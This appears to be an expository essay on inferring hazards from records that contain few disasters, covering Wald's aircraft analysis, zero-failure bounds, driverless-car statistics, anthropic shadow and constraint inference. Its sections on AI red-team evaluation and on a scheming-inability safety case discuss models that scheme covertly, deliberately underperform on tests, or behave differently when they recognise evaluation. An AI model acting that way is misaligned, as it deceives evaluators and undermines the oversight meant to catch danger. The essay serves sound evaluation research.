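# Learning what is dangerous from data that contains almost no disasters

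## How disasters go missing from data

People and machines learn what is dangerous largely from records such as accident reports, hospital registries, driving logs and chatbot transcripts. A hazard is a state, action or input that leads to serious harm with some probability. Ordinary statistics could identify hazards if records contained many of them along with their consequences, but most records contain long stretches in which nothing went badly wrong. Such a stretch is called a clean record, meaning a set of trials in which nobody observed a disaster.

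A record with no disasters may mean that the activity is safe, that nobody tried the dangerous thing, or that those who tried it are missing from the data. Survivorship bias is the error of treating the cases that came through safely as if they represented all cases. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) gives an example from finance. The average return of today's mutual funds overstates the industry's performance because funds that did badly have closed or merged and dropped out of the average. Correcting the error requires knowing the exposure, which is how often a state, action or input occurred, regardless of the outcome.

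### Three ways out of the record

Competent agents avoid disasters. Drivers brake and climbers turn back, so their logs show a danger escaped or no danger at all. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measures how this affects a learner. A driving world model is a generative model that predicts the next seconds of camera footage from the present scene and a planned path, so that a car can preview a manoeuvre before making it. The usual training sets consist almost entirely of collision-free driving, and the risky moments they do contain nearly always end safely.

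The researchers took 100 dashcam scenes that had ended in real collisions. They gave each model one frame from about half a second before the impact and the path the car actually took, and had it generate the rest. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, produced a collision in 9 and 12 of the scenes, respectively. In the others, the generated car often slowed or stopped instead of following the supplied path, or the other vehicle kept pace so that the gap never closed, or it vanished. A new model trained on accident videos as well as routine driving produced the collision in 86 scenes. Some of the improvement may be because the new model was trained on footage from the same collection as the test scenes and with a modified objective. But it generated a crash in only 8% of uneventful clips from that collection, so it had not merely learned to expect crashes in that kind of footage.

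The bias also affects decisions. The researchers moved a pedestrian dummy across the path of a test van and used each model to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model led to braking every time, compared with 30% of cases for Vista.

Other disasters are missing because the sample is too small to contain them. Suppose the harm rate, the probability that one trial from a stated distribution ends in harm by a stated rule, is one in a million. A fleet that logs 100,000 trials then has about a 90% chance of seeing no harm at all, even if it records every harm that occurs. According to *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), most of the available data carry little information about such events, and the amount of data needed often grows dramatically with their rarity. The paper separates this problem from the better-known one that driving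 involves many variables, such as weather, road layout and the habits of other road users. Describing the scene more compactly helps with the many variables but doesn't add crashes to the data.

Some disasters happen but leave no usable entry in the data because somebody lost, withheld or filtered the record. Statisticians distinguish between censoring and truncation, and *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* (2026) illustrates both with medical studies. A patient who stops attending is censored, which means they stay in the data but their outcome is only partly known. Truncation leaves patients out of the data entirely, as when someone dies before the study begins enrolling. Truncation is worse for anyone looking for hazards, because nothing in the data shows that a case is missing.

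Selective reporting can also keep disasters out of the data. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) notes that collections such as the AI Incident Database over-represent highly visible events, and proposes replacing single estimates with intervals that widen as the unreported fraction grows. In the extreme case, a disaster leaves no observers, so anyone able to read the record will necessarily find no such disaster in it.

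### The survivor identity

One line of arithmetic links what survivors show to what happened. Let exposure(x) be how often x occurred, and let h(x) be the chance that x is fatal. A fraction 1 − h(x) of the occurrences comes through, so

frequency of x among survivors ∝ exposure(x) × (1 − h(x))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The survivors' record gives only the left-hand side. If x hardly ever appears there, either exposure(x) is close to zero or h(x) is close to one: nobody tried it, or it killed those who did. Intermediate cases are just as ambiguous, because a small exposure to a mild hazard gives the same product as a large exposure to a deadly one. More data on survivors will measure the product more precisely and still not split it.

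Suppose that 1,000 planes each take a single hit, either in the engine or in the fuselage. Back at base, mechanics count 200 planes with a hole in the engine and 475 with a hole in the fuselage. The other 325 never return. How deadly each kind of hit is depends on how the 1,000 hits fell:

| Assumed split of the hits | Planes lost to engine hits | Planes lost to fuselage hits |
|---|---|---|
| 500 engine, 500 fuselage | 300 of 500 (60%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |
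| 200 engine, 800 fuselage | 0 of 200 (0%) | 325 of 800 (about 41%) |

Both rows match the mechanics' count exactly, but they imply that the armour belongs in opposite places. The engine is the deadlier place to be hit if there were more than about 296 engine hits, and the fuselage is if there were fewer. Damage reports alone cannot settle which is true, even from a million planes instead of a thousand. An engineer would also need information from another source, such as that engines take about half the hits.

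The count does limit how deadly a hit can be. The engines cannot have taken more than 525 hits (200 on planes that returned, plus one for each of the 325 lost planes), so an engine hit brings down a plane at most 62% of the time. By the same reasoning, the limit for a fuselage hit is 41%. In *Gone with the Planes*, Fe (2022) interprets the wartime research behind this example as a forerunner of partial identification, a branch of statistics that reports the whole range of values compatible with the data when the data are not enough to determine a single value.

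Calculating even these caps requires knowing how many planes were lost. Without that count, the mechanics could still work out, assuming hits were split evenly, that a plane is about 2.4 times as likely to survive a fuselage hit as an engine hit. That ratio would be the same whether the air force had lost 325 planes or 30,000.

Ecologists face the same limit with presence-only data, which record where people saw a species but not where they looked and found none. *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data* (2012) concludes that such data can at best yield a relative rate of occurrence, not an absolute one. Exposure and outcome are also confused here, because the records alone can't show whether a species has few sightings because it is rare or because observers ignore it. In an example from *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for models that map where species live, grass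 may have few records because observers prefer to record edelweiss, while edelweiss may have few because it is rare.

### What Wald assumed and estimated

The aircraft example comes from the work of Abraham Wald, a mathematician who spent part of the Second World War in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. In the popular story, officers want to armour the parts of returning bombers with the most holes, and Wald tells them to armour the parts with the fewest. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, looked for evidence of the story's most dramatic scenes and found very little. The surviving evidence consists of eight technical memoranda and a few remarks by W. Allen Wallis, the group's director.

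One of those remarks, in a 1980 note that Conversable Economist reprints, supports the core of the story. Wallis recalled that the military leaned towards protecting the most-hit parts, and that Wald assumed "on good evidence" that hits were spread evenly over the planes. So the reasoning is authentic, but the dramatic exchange with the officers is a reconstruction. The familiar picture of a plane covered in red dots is not based on Wald's data. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced it to Cameron Moll, a web conference speaker who plotted made-up dots on an aircraft outline around 2005. Some of the dots are in the area that the Luftwaffe had identified as most vulnerable, where returning planes should have few holes.

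Wald's memoranda were published as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980). Most of them deal with how likely a plane is to survive a hit, a simpler question than where to put armour. The inputs are the number of planes that went into combat and the number that came back with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. In the simplest case, Wald assumed that enemy fire brought down every lost plane, that the sample was large enough to ignore chance variation, and that a plane had the same probability q of surviving each hit, however many it had already taken.

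He then imagined the same battle with dummy bullets. Every plane comes home from it, and a proportion bᵢ carries i hits. With live ammunition only a fraction qⁱ of those planes would return, so the proportion that mechanics actually see, aᵢ, equals bᵢ × qⁱ. Turned round, bᵢ = aᵢ/qⁱ. The planes with at least one hit must add up to everything except the untouched share a₀, which leaves one equation with one unknown:

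a₁/q + a₂/q² + … + aₙ/qⁿ = 1 − a₀

In one hypothetical mission, 240 of 400 planes return untouched, 68 return with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four, and 41 do not return. The equation gives q, the probability that a plane survives a hit, as 0.85, so a hit brings down a plane 15% of the time. Wald also compared a mission from which 80% of planes return untouched with one from which only 30% do, and got nearly the same q for both (0.85 and 0.87). How often planes are hit depends on their exposure and doesn't affect how deadly a hit is.

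In the fifth memorandum, Wald considered the parts of the plane separately. He noted that if all the holes on returning planes are in one area, either no bullet hit the other area or every bullet that did was fatal. Data from the returning planes alone cannot distinguish these cases. Each part's exposure, meaning its share of all hits, therefore had to be estimated another way. Wald said it could come from the known dispersion of the guns, from test firings with dummy bullets or, as in his worked example, from the part's share of the surface facing the attack. The plane's chance of surviving a hit to a given part is then that part's share of the holes on returning planes, divided by its exposure, times q.

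For the 400-plane mission, the engines make up 26.9% of the area and have 19.3% of the 202 holes. The chance that a plane survives an engine hit is 0.193/0.269 × 0.85 = 0.61, so an engine hit downs the plane 39% of the time. The fuselage has twice as many holes as the engines, 78 against 39, but it is also a larger target, and a hit there downs the plane only 5% of the time.

These results are only as accurate as the exposure figures. Wald knew that the area a plane exposes to the guns changes with the angle of attack, and in the seventh memorandum he asked what could still be concluded if exposure were entirely unknown. He found a lower bound on a plane's chance of surviving a hit to a given part by assuming that every other part was invulnerable and attributing all the losses to that one. The 62% cap on engine hits above comes from the same step.

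Wald also allowed for damage that accumulates. In one example, he assumed that a plane's chance of surviving each further hit is between 0.8 and 0.9 times its chance of surviving the one before, which put its chance of surviving the first hit between 0.844 and 0.974. Chance variation adds further uncertainty, and with 500 planes and an estimated 0.85 chance of surviving a hit, his 95% confidence limits were 0.801 and 0.912.

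The last memorandum separates hits by type of ammunition. In its data, which are again hypothetical, the most dangerous hit is a 20-mm cannon shell to the engine, which destroys the plane with probability 0.534. Returning planes have 50 cannon holes, 7 of them in the engine, where about 12 would be expected from its share of the exposed area. The estimate therefore depends on roughly five missing holes, which shows how thin the evidence for the worst hazard can be. Casselman is nearly right that Wald said nothing about what the military should do, but Wald does write in this memorandum that such results "can be used as guides for locating protective armor". According to the publisher's notice for Wald (1980), analysts later applied the method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

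### What has to come from outside

Besides the damaged planes, Wald had the number that set out and an independent estimate of where bullets land. Other ways of finding hazards in records without disasters also depend on information that the survivors cannot supply. Constraint inference takes demonstrations that avoid forbidden states or actions and uses the agent's goals to infer what is forbidden. If a driver has every reason to take a shorter road but avoids it, something is probably wrong with the road. Statistical bounds on the harm rate require a count of trials. Near misses, which could have ended in disaster but by chance did not, provide examples of partial failure. An engineer with access to the system can search for failures deliberately. Extrapolating from mild events to severe ones requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail. Sometimes another agent has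 already encountered the hazard and left a record of the failure.

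## What a record without disasters proves

A record without disasters means little unless we know how many trials it covers. Ten safe flights are compatible with a high crash rate, but ten million make one hard to believe. From the number of trials, we can calculate the highest harm rate that is still plausible. We can also calculate how much the record should change the view of someone who is unsure whether they are dealing with a dangerous system or a safer one.

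### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that n trials are independent and that each has the same harm rate p. One trial ends safely with probability 1 − p, so all n end safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the harm rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

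When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and that of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 10 clean trials, the exact bound is 26% and the approximation gives 30%. After 100, they are 2.95% and 3%, and the difference is negligible for larger n. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits the result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in a medical journal in 1983 under the title "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

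The upper bound on the harm rate rules out only rates that would have made a clean record unlikely. It is not an estimate of the harm rate, which could be zero. Nor does it mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below it, since that chance also depends on how plausible each rate was before the trials. The bound applies only to the kind of trial that was run and the kind of harm that the scoring rule can detect.

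### Driverless miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied this arithmetic to road deaths. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

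The robotaxi company Waymo has driven almost that far. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) puts its driverless mileage at 271 million by the end of June 2026. If no crash in those miles had killed anyone, the upper bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about level with the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. But Waymo's headline figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether anyone died. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, because the upper bound after one event in n trials is about 4.74/n.

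Serious crashes are common enough to support a firmer conclusion than deaths do. According to Waymo's own data, its cars had driven about 220.6 million miles in five areas by March 2026 and had 47 fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. Those rounded figures imply about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 50. If the human benchmark is right, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about a sixth of the human rate. Having no deaths over the same distance would be much weaker evidence, because human drivers would have had only two or three fatalities. When crashes of every severity are counted, a smaller sample is enough. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human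 drivers.

Waymo's results in Atlanta show how little a short clean record can prove. Waymo (2026) estimates that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles its fleet drove there. The fleet had none, according to ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data*. A fleet as dangerous as a typical driver would have had a 30% chance of the same result, and the upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 2.5 times the human rate.

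All these figures apply only to the roads the cars drove on, so a record of city driving, however long, cannot bound the harm rate on a mountain pass. Quartz (2026) reports analysts cautioning that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, whereas the 275-million-mile figure is based on a nationwide death rate that includes country roads.

### How far a clean record should move a belief

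People who decide whether to release a system often have to choose between two rates, such as last year's harm rate and the halved rate that a developer hopes to have reached. Let p₁ be the higher rate and p₀ the lower one. The likelihood ratio, which is how probable an observation is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under the other, comes straight from the formula for a clean record:

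likelihood ratio = (1 − p₁)ⁿ / (1 − p₀)ⁿ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more the clean record favours the lower rate. Someone's odds on the higher rate after seeing the record should equal their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

Kaur considers a language model that gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The two candidate harm rates are 0.001 and 0.0005. A model would produce a clean record 59.4% of the time at the higher rate and 77.1% of the time at the lower rate, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a 44% chance. The change is small because the expected number of harmful replies in 520 prompts is below one at either rate. For a fixed number of prompts,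 the ratio moves closer to 1 as the harm gets rarer, so a clean record is weaker evidence about rarer harms.

Turned round, the formula tells testers how many clean trials they need. They first choose r, the lower rate as a fraction of the higher one; τ, the likelihood ratio they will accept as good enough; and N, the largest number of independent trials they can afford. The necessary number of trials is about −ln τ / (p₁(1 − r)). Setting this equal to N and solving for the harm rate gives a boundary:

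p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

Kaur's first theorem is that, for any harm rate above this boundary, some number of clean trials that the tester can run is enough to meet the standard. The second is that no such number is enough for rates below the boundary, however varied the prompts. If a tester can run at most 100,000 trials, wants to distinguish a harm rate from half that rate, and requires only that a clean record halve the odds of danger, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000.

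Halving the odds of danger is a low standard. Kaur bases the right standard on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses seem equally likely at first, the clean record has to cut the odds of danger by a factor of 100. The table gives the number of independent clean trials needed to meet several standards, again assuming that the lower rate is half the higher one.

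| What the clean record has to achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this harm rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of danger fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Odds of danger fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of danger fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

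The first row applies the zero-failure bound in reverse. Of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined, seven have more than 299 items, but the largest has 2,100, so none can meet the same 5% standard for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Even lower rates matter for a widely used product. A chatbot that answered ten million requests a day with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 would give 100 harmful replies daily.

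Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the harm rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. In Kaur's simulations, AdvBench had only a 22.6% chance of detecting that fall, so a developer learns very little from finding no significant difference between two versions on such a benchmark.

The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the exact position of the boundary depends on the comparison and the scoring rule. The boundary falls by half if the comparison is with a model that never causes harm rather than one that causes half as much. A stricter judge who counts borderline replies as harmful will find a higher harm rate, which may be high enough to measure, but it will include milder harms than the original rate did. Kaur doesn't say that any particular danger, such as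 help with biological weapons, lies below the boundary, because nobody has measured those rates well. If a danger does lie below it, a larger benchmark won't settle the matter, and testers will need another kind of evidence or a way to sample the failures on purpose.

### One failure against a clean sheet

A single harmful reply might seem to outweigh any number of safe ones. Whether it does depends on how many failures the tester had reason to expect. If exactly one of n trials fails, the likelihood ratio is (1/r) × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻¹. For 520 prompts, with the lower rate at half the higher one, this gives:

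| Higher harm rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean sheet | Likelihood ratio of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A clean record and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the harm rate is about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), which is 1.33 in 1,000 for 520 prompts. At that rate, a clean record divides the odds of danger by about 1.4, and one failure multiplies them by the same factor. At lower rates, the failure is stronger evidence. For very rare harms, it nearly doubles the odds, while a clean record barely changes them. With 100,000 prompts, the rate at which the two are equally strong drops to about 7 in a million.

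Kaur uses the other side of the crossing to defend benchmarks, because at a harm rate of 1 in 100, a record with no failures provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. The comparison is less striking than it sounds, because both results are evidence of safety at that rate. The tester would expect about five failures from the more dangerous model and two or three from the safer one, so even a single failure suggests the safer model. A single failure is evidence of danger only when the more dangerous model's harm rate is below about 1 in 375.

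All of this concerns how often a model causes harm. When the question is instead whether a model can produce a certain output at all, one failure that testers can reproduce is nearly decisive evidence that it can. A record with no failures is very weak evidence that it can't, because a model that can produce the output but rarely does would usually have the same record.

### Similar prompts and sharper tests

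The sample sizes above assume independent trials, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template or paraphrase a single request in several ways. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the tenth version adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group of related prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

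Even a weak correlation between prompts in the same family makes a clean run much weaker evidence. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean run rises from about 1 in 174 to roughly 1 in 50. The second bound is only a guide, since the design effect is an approximation. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which represents the dependence between prompts directly.

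Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The company tested 328 prompts and reported that four had drawn a response worse than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the harm rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. In one of the four cases, about half of the responses were harmful. The harm rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users, can't be calculated from the card. Kaur looked at nine such documents from AI developers and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total. No result came with enough information to correct for similarity between prompts.

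A tester can gain more by improving the test than by lengthening it. Let q₁ be the probability that a test elicits harm from a dangerous model, and q₀ the same probability for an acceptable model. After n independent runs without harm, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ. If a skilled team's attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed attack gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A fixed benchmark for distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate needs about 4,400 prompts, all without a harmful response, to reach the same ratio.

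However high an attack's success rate, its failure is evidence that a model is acceptable only if the attack succeeds more often against dangerous models than against acceptable ones. If it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed attacks together provide slightly less evidence than one failure of the sharper attack. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real attacks.

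Testers also have to count attacks correctly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each in response to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry over nothing from the first.

Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. For a catastrophe that nobody has seen, the control can only be a guess at the dangerous model, and a test that catches the control may miss a model that is actually dangerous. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them would also make q₁ look higher than it is.

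### The Google DeepMind safety case

Developers have begun to use clean test results in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model could do this only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and enough situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Gemini 2.5 Pro had performed poorly on tests of these abilities, so the company inferred that the model lacked at least one of them.

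Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument for about a day a week over three months. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They did not express this comparison as a numerical likelihood ratio, because the tests overlapped and any figures would have been highly subjective. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on the chosen tasks, but weak support to the claim that mattered, that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use.

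More tests of the same kind would not be enough, because the safety case needed to show that the model lacked an ability, and the tests only recorded its behaviour on particular tasks. The model might have deliberately underperformed, and the developers had offered no proof that it hadn't. It might also do better in use, with tools and accumulated context that the tests lacked. The reviewers concluded that behavioural tests alone can't justify such a high-stakes decision when the model's inner workings remain opaque. They also wanted evidence about the developer's processes and organisation, as in aviation and nuclear power.

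They also questioned whether a system needs exceptional stealth to do severe damage. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. Both were accidents in which nobody was hiding anything, so they don't show that a scheming model would succeed, but they weaken the premise that ordinary oversight reliably stops severe harm. If that premise is false, a clean result on tests of stealth doesn't show that a system can't do severe damage, however many trials were run.

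The review also has limits. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind. They deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter a developer's bias towards its own case. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the document in its release decision or meant it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision.

### When only survivors can read the record

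*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on the geological record understate the risk of catastrophes that can destroy their observers, such as an asteroid impact that sterilises the Earth, because nobody would survive to study the record. The paper uses "anthropic shadow" to mean the region of severe and recent events that nobody could be alive to observe. Car crashes and harmful replies are different because other people can still read the log afterwards.

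Their simplest model has one period of history, such as a million years, and one possible catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. The eruption occurs with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. People exist at the end of the period either because there was no eruption, with probability 1 − P, or because there was one and they survived, with probability PQ. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that an eruption occurred, given that people are there to ask, is

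PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If the chance of an eruption is P = 0.5 and the chance that life survives one is Q = 0.1, the share of inhabited planets with an eruption in their past is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Suppose there are 1,000 planets like the Earth. Five hundred have no eruption and keep their inhabitants. The other 500 have one, and life continues on 50 of them. So 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times that frequency.

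For rare eruptions this factor approaches 1/Q, or 10 in the example, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust an estimate based on the historical record if the event in question would be sure to wipe out humanity. They apply the argument to supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares, when the estimates for these hazards come largely from traces on Earth.

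The arithmetic is correct. The dispute is about whether someone on an inhabited planet should multiply the frequency they find by 5.5.

### The objections

*Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), a post by tobycrisford on the Effective Altruism Forum, changes one detail of the model, so that the catastrophe never kills anyone but sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green. Planets whose skies are still blue after a million years will have had fewer catastrophes than average, by the same arithmetic. Yet their inhabitants have no reason to adjust their estimates of the rate, because once they have counted the catastrophes in their past, the chance that the sky stayed blue depends only on that count and not on the underlying rate.

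*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) reaches the same conclusion. The factor of 5.5 comes from assuming that the true chance is 1 in 2 and working out what survivors would probably find. Someone reading the record needs to know which true chance best explains what they found, including the fact that life survived. A longer history shows the difference. Suppose that eleven periods have passed with exactly one eruption, and that an eruption still kills everyone nine times in ten. The table compares two possible values for the chance of an eruption in each period.

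| | Chance of eruption 1 in 2 | Chance of eruption 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
| Both happen | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a history with one eruption is about four times as likely if eruptions are frequent. But frequent eruptions make survival about 280 times less likely, as the first row shows. With both effects included, the history is about 72 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11, the frequency in the record, as it is if eruptions are frequent. Thomas attributes the mistake to base-rate neglect, because the 5.5-fold correction uses the middle row and leaves out the first.

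Defenders of the shadow can reply that survivors should ignore the first row, since nobody could have observed their own extinction. Thomas answers by imagining two observers, Jack on Earth and Jill on a Mars where volcanoes threaten nobody. Jill could have discovered that an eruption had ended life on Earth, so Earth's survival is evidence for her that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack has read the same geological record and knows everything else that Jill knows about the two planets. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. That has no bearing on volcanoes, so if Jill should trust the observed frequency, Jack should too.

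*Against Anthropic Shadow* uses a game of Russian roulette to make a similar point. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Players who keep the same gun for a second round have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while players who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, so surviving the first round is evidence about which gun the player picked. Commenting on the post, Jonas Moss at first argued that survivors must take their survival for granted. Moss later conceded that it seemed incoherent to do this when learning about the guns but not when choosing between them, but remained uncomfortable with reasoning as if people could have observed their own non-existence.

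The post does find one set of assumptions under which the shadow appears. There must be a very large number of inhabited planets, and observers must regard themselves as a random sample of only those beings who live at the same stage of their planet's history. Somebody was then bound to survive to this stage somewhere, so survival is no longer evidence of a low rate of disasters. But the effect depends on this choice of comparison group, and outside a simple model it isn't clear what "the same stage" would mean. The post points out that Bostrom himself rejects the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in history that humanity will end soon, because that argument depends on a similar choice.

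Thomas also relies on a contestable assumption. Jill has to treat the stated chance of an eruption as her own degree of belief, even though eruptions affect how many people will ever live. This rule fails under some theories of self-location that begin with a person who doesn't know who or when they are. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on such a strange starting point, but philosophers haven't settled the matter. The shadow also still has defenders, including Turchin (2022), who estimates in *A Pin and a Balloon* that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years. Turchin worries more that a catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off.

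### What depends on the dispute

In 1983 the physicists Hut and Rees argued that particle colliders could not destroy the Earth by triggering a collapse of the vacuum, because cosmic rays have produced more violent collisions for billions of years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this history is not evidence of safety, since nobody would survive a collapse to record it. If Thomas is right, the long survival is good evidence. Applying the zero-failure bound to the universe's 13.7 billion years gives an average of at least 4.5 billion years between such events at any one place. Tegmark and Bostrom had tried to avoid this selection effect by using the age at which planets form, and arrived at 2.5 billion years with the same confidence. The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, so the dispute has little practical effect where evidence like planet formation ages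 exists.

It has a much larger effect on estimates of natural extinction risk. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Taken at face value, that record is about a million times more likely if the extinction rate is 1 in 100 million per year than if it is 7 in 100,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall considered the possibility that a species needs a long time to develop before it can study its own past. In the extreme case, where this takes the whole 200,000 years, their correction leaves the record with no information about the extinction rate. Thomas objects that the correction treats humanity's survival to that point as given, when that survival is itself the evidence.

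Ordinary survivorship bias still exists even if Thomas is right. Thomas compares a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet with one who picks ten young people on that diet and finds that all of them reach 100. Nobody in either group has had a fatal heart attack. The second researcher has good evidence that the diet is healthy, but the first does not, because he would have found centenarians even if the diet were harmful. A record without disasters is like the second researcher's evidence if someone chose the cases before the outcomes were known, and otherwise it is like the first's.

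Independent evidence can make the question less important. Ćirković and colleagues note that telescopes can count asteroids directly and that astronomers can observe exploding stars in other galaxies, where the explosions pose no threat. Hazards that people created recently are harder to assess, because deep history seldom contains any trials of them.

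## Inferring constraints from what competent agents avoid

A clean record gives no bound on the harm rate of an action that nobody tried. But the fact that nobody tried it can be evidence if the people involved were competent and had something to gain by trying it. Constraint inference uses this reasoning to conclude that if none of them took an available higher-reward route, a constraint probably ruled it out.

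*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how to infer a constraint from an expert's behavior with an example of two bridges. Agents get more reward the sooner they reach a goal, and the lower bridge is quicker, but a lion lives on it. An expert who knows this takes the upper bridge. An agent trained in a simulator without the lion takes the lower one, and in the real world the lion would eat it. Someone who knows that agents are rewarded for speed can infer from the expert's detour that something is wrong with the lower bridge, without having heard of the lion or seen anyone eaten.

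Wald needed an outside estimate of how many bullets hit each part of a plane, because the record of surviving planes lacked this information. Here we can use the reward to predict how often a competent agent would cross the lower bridge if nothing were wrong with it. The absence of crossings needs an explanation only if the predicted frequency is high. Agents usually keep out of a region larger than the disaster itself, because they also avoid positions from which they could no longer escape it.

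### The decision problem

The usual model is a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, such as a position and speed, and takes an action a, such as turning the wheel. The dynamics determine the next state. The reward r(s, a) scores each action, and the constraint c(s, a) is a second function that is positive wherever the action is forbidden. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one that

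maximises the expected total of r(sₜ, aₜ), subject to c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t

This is a hard constraint, which allows no exceptions. A soft constraint limits only the expected total cost, so an agent may enter a bad state as long as it rarely does. An engineer who knows the reward, the dynamics and the constraint can search for the best policy. In constraint inference, the engineer knows the reward but not c, and has demonstrations from agents who have already solved the problem.

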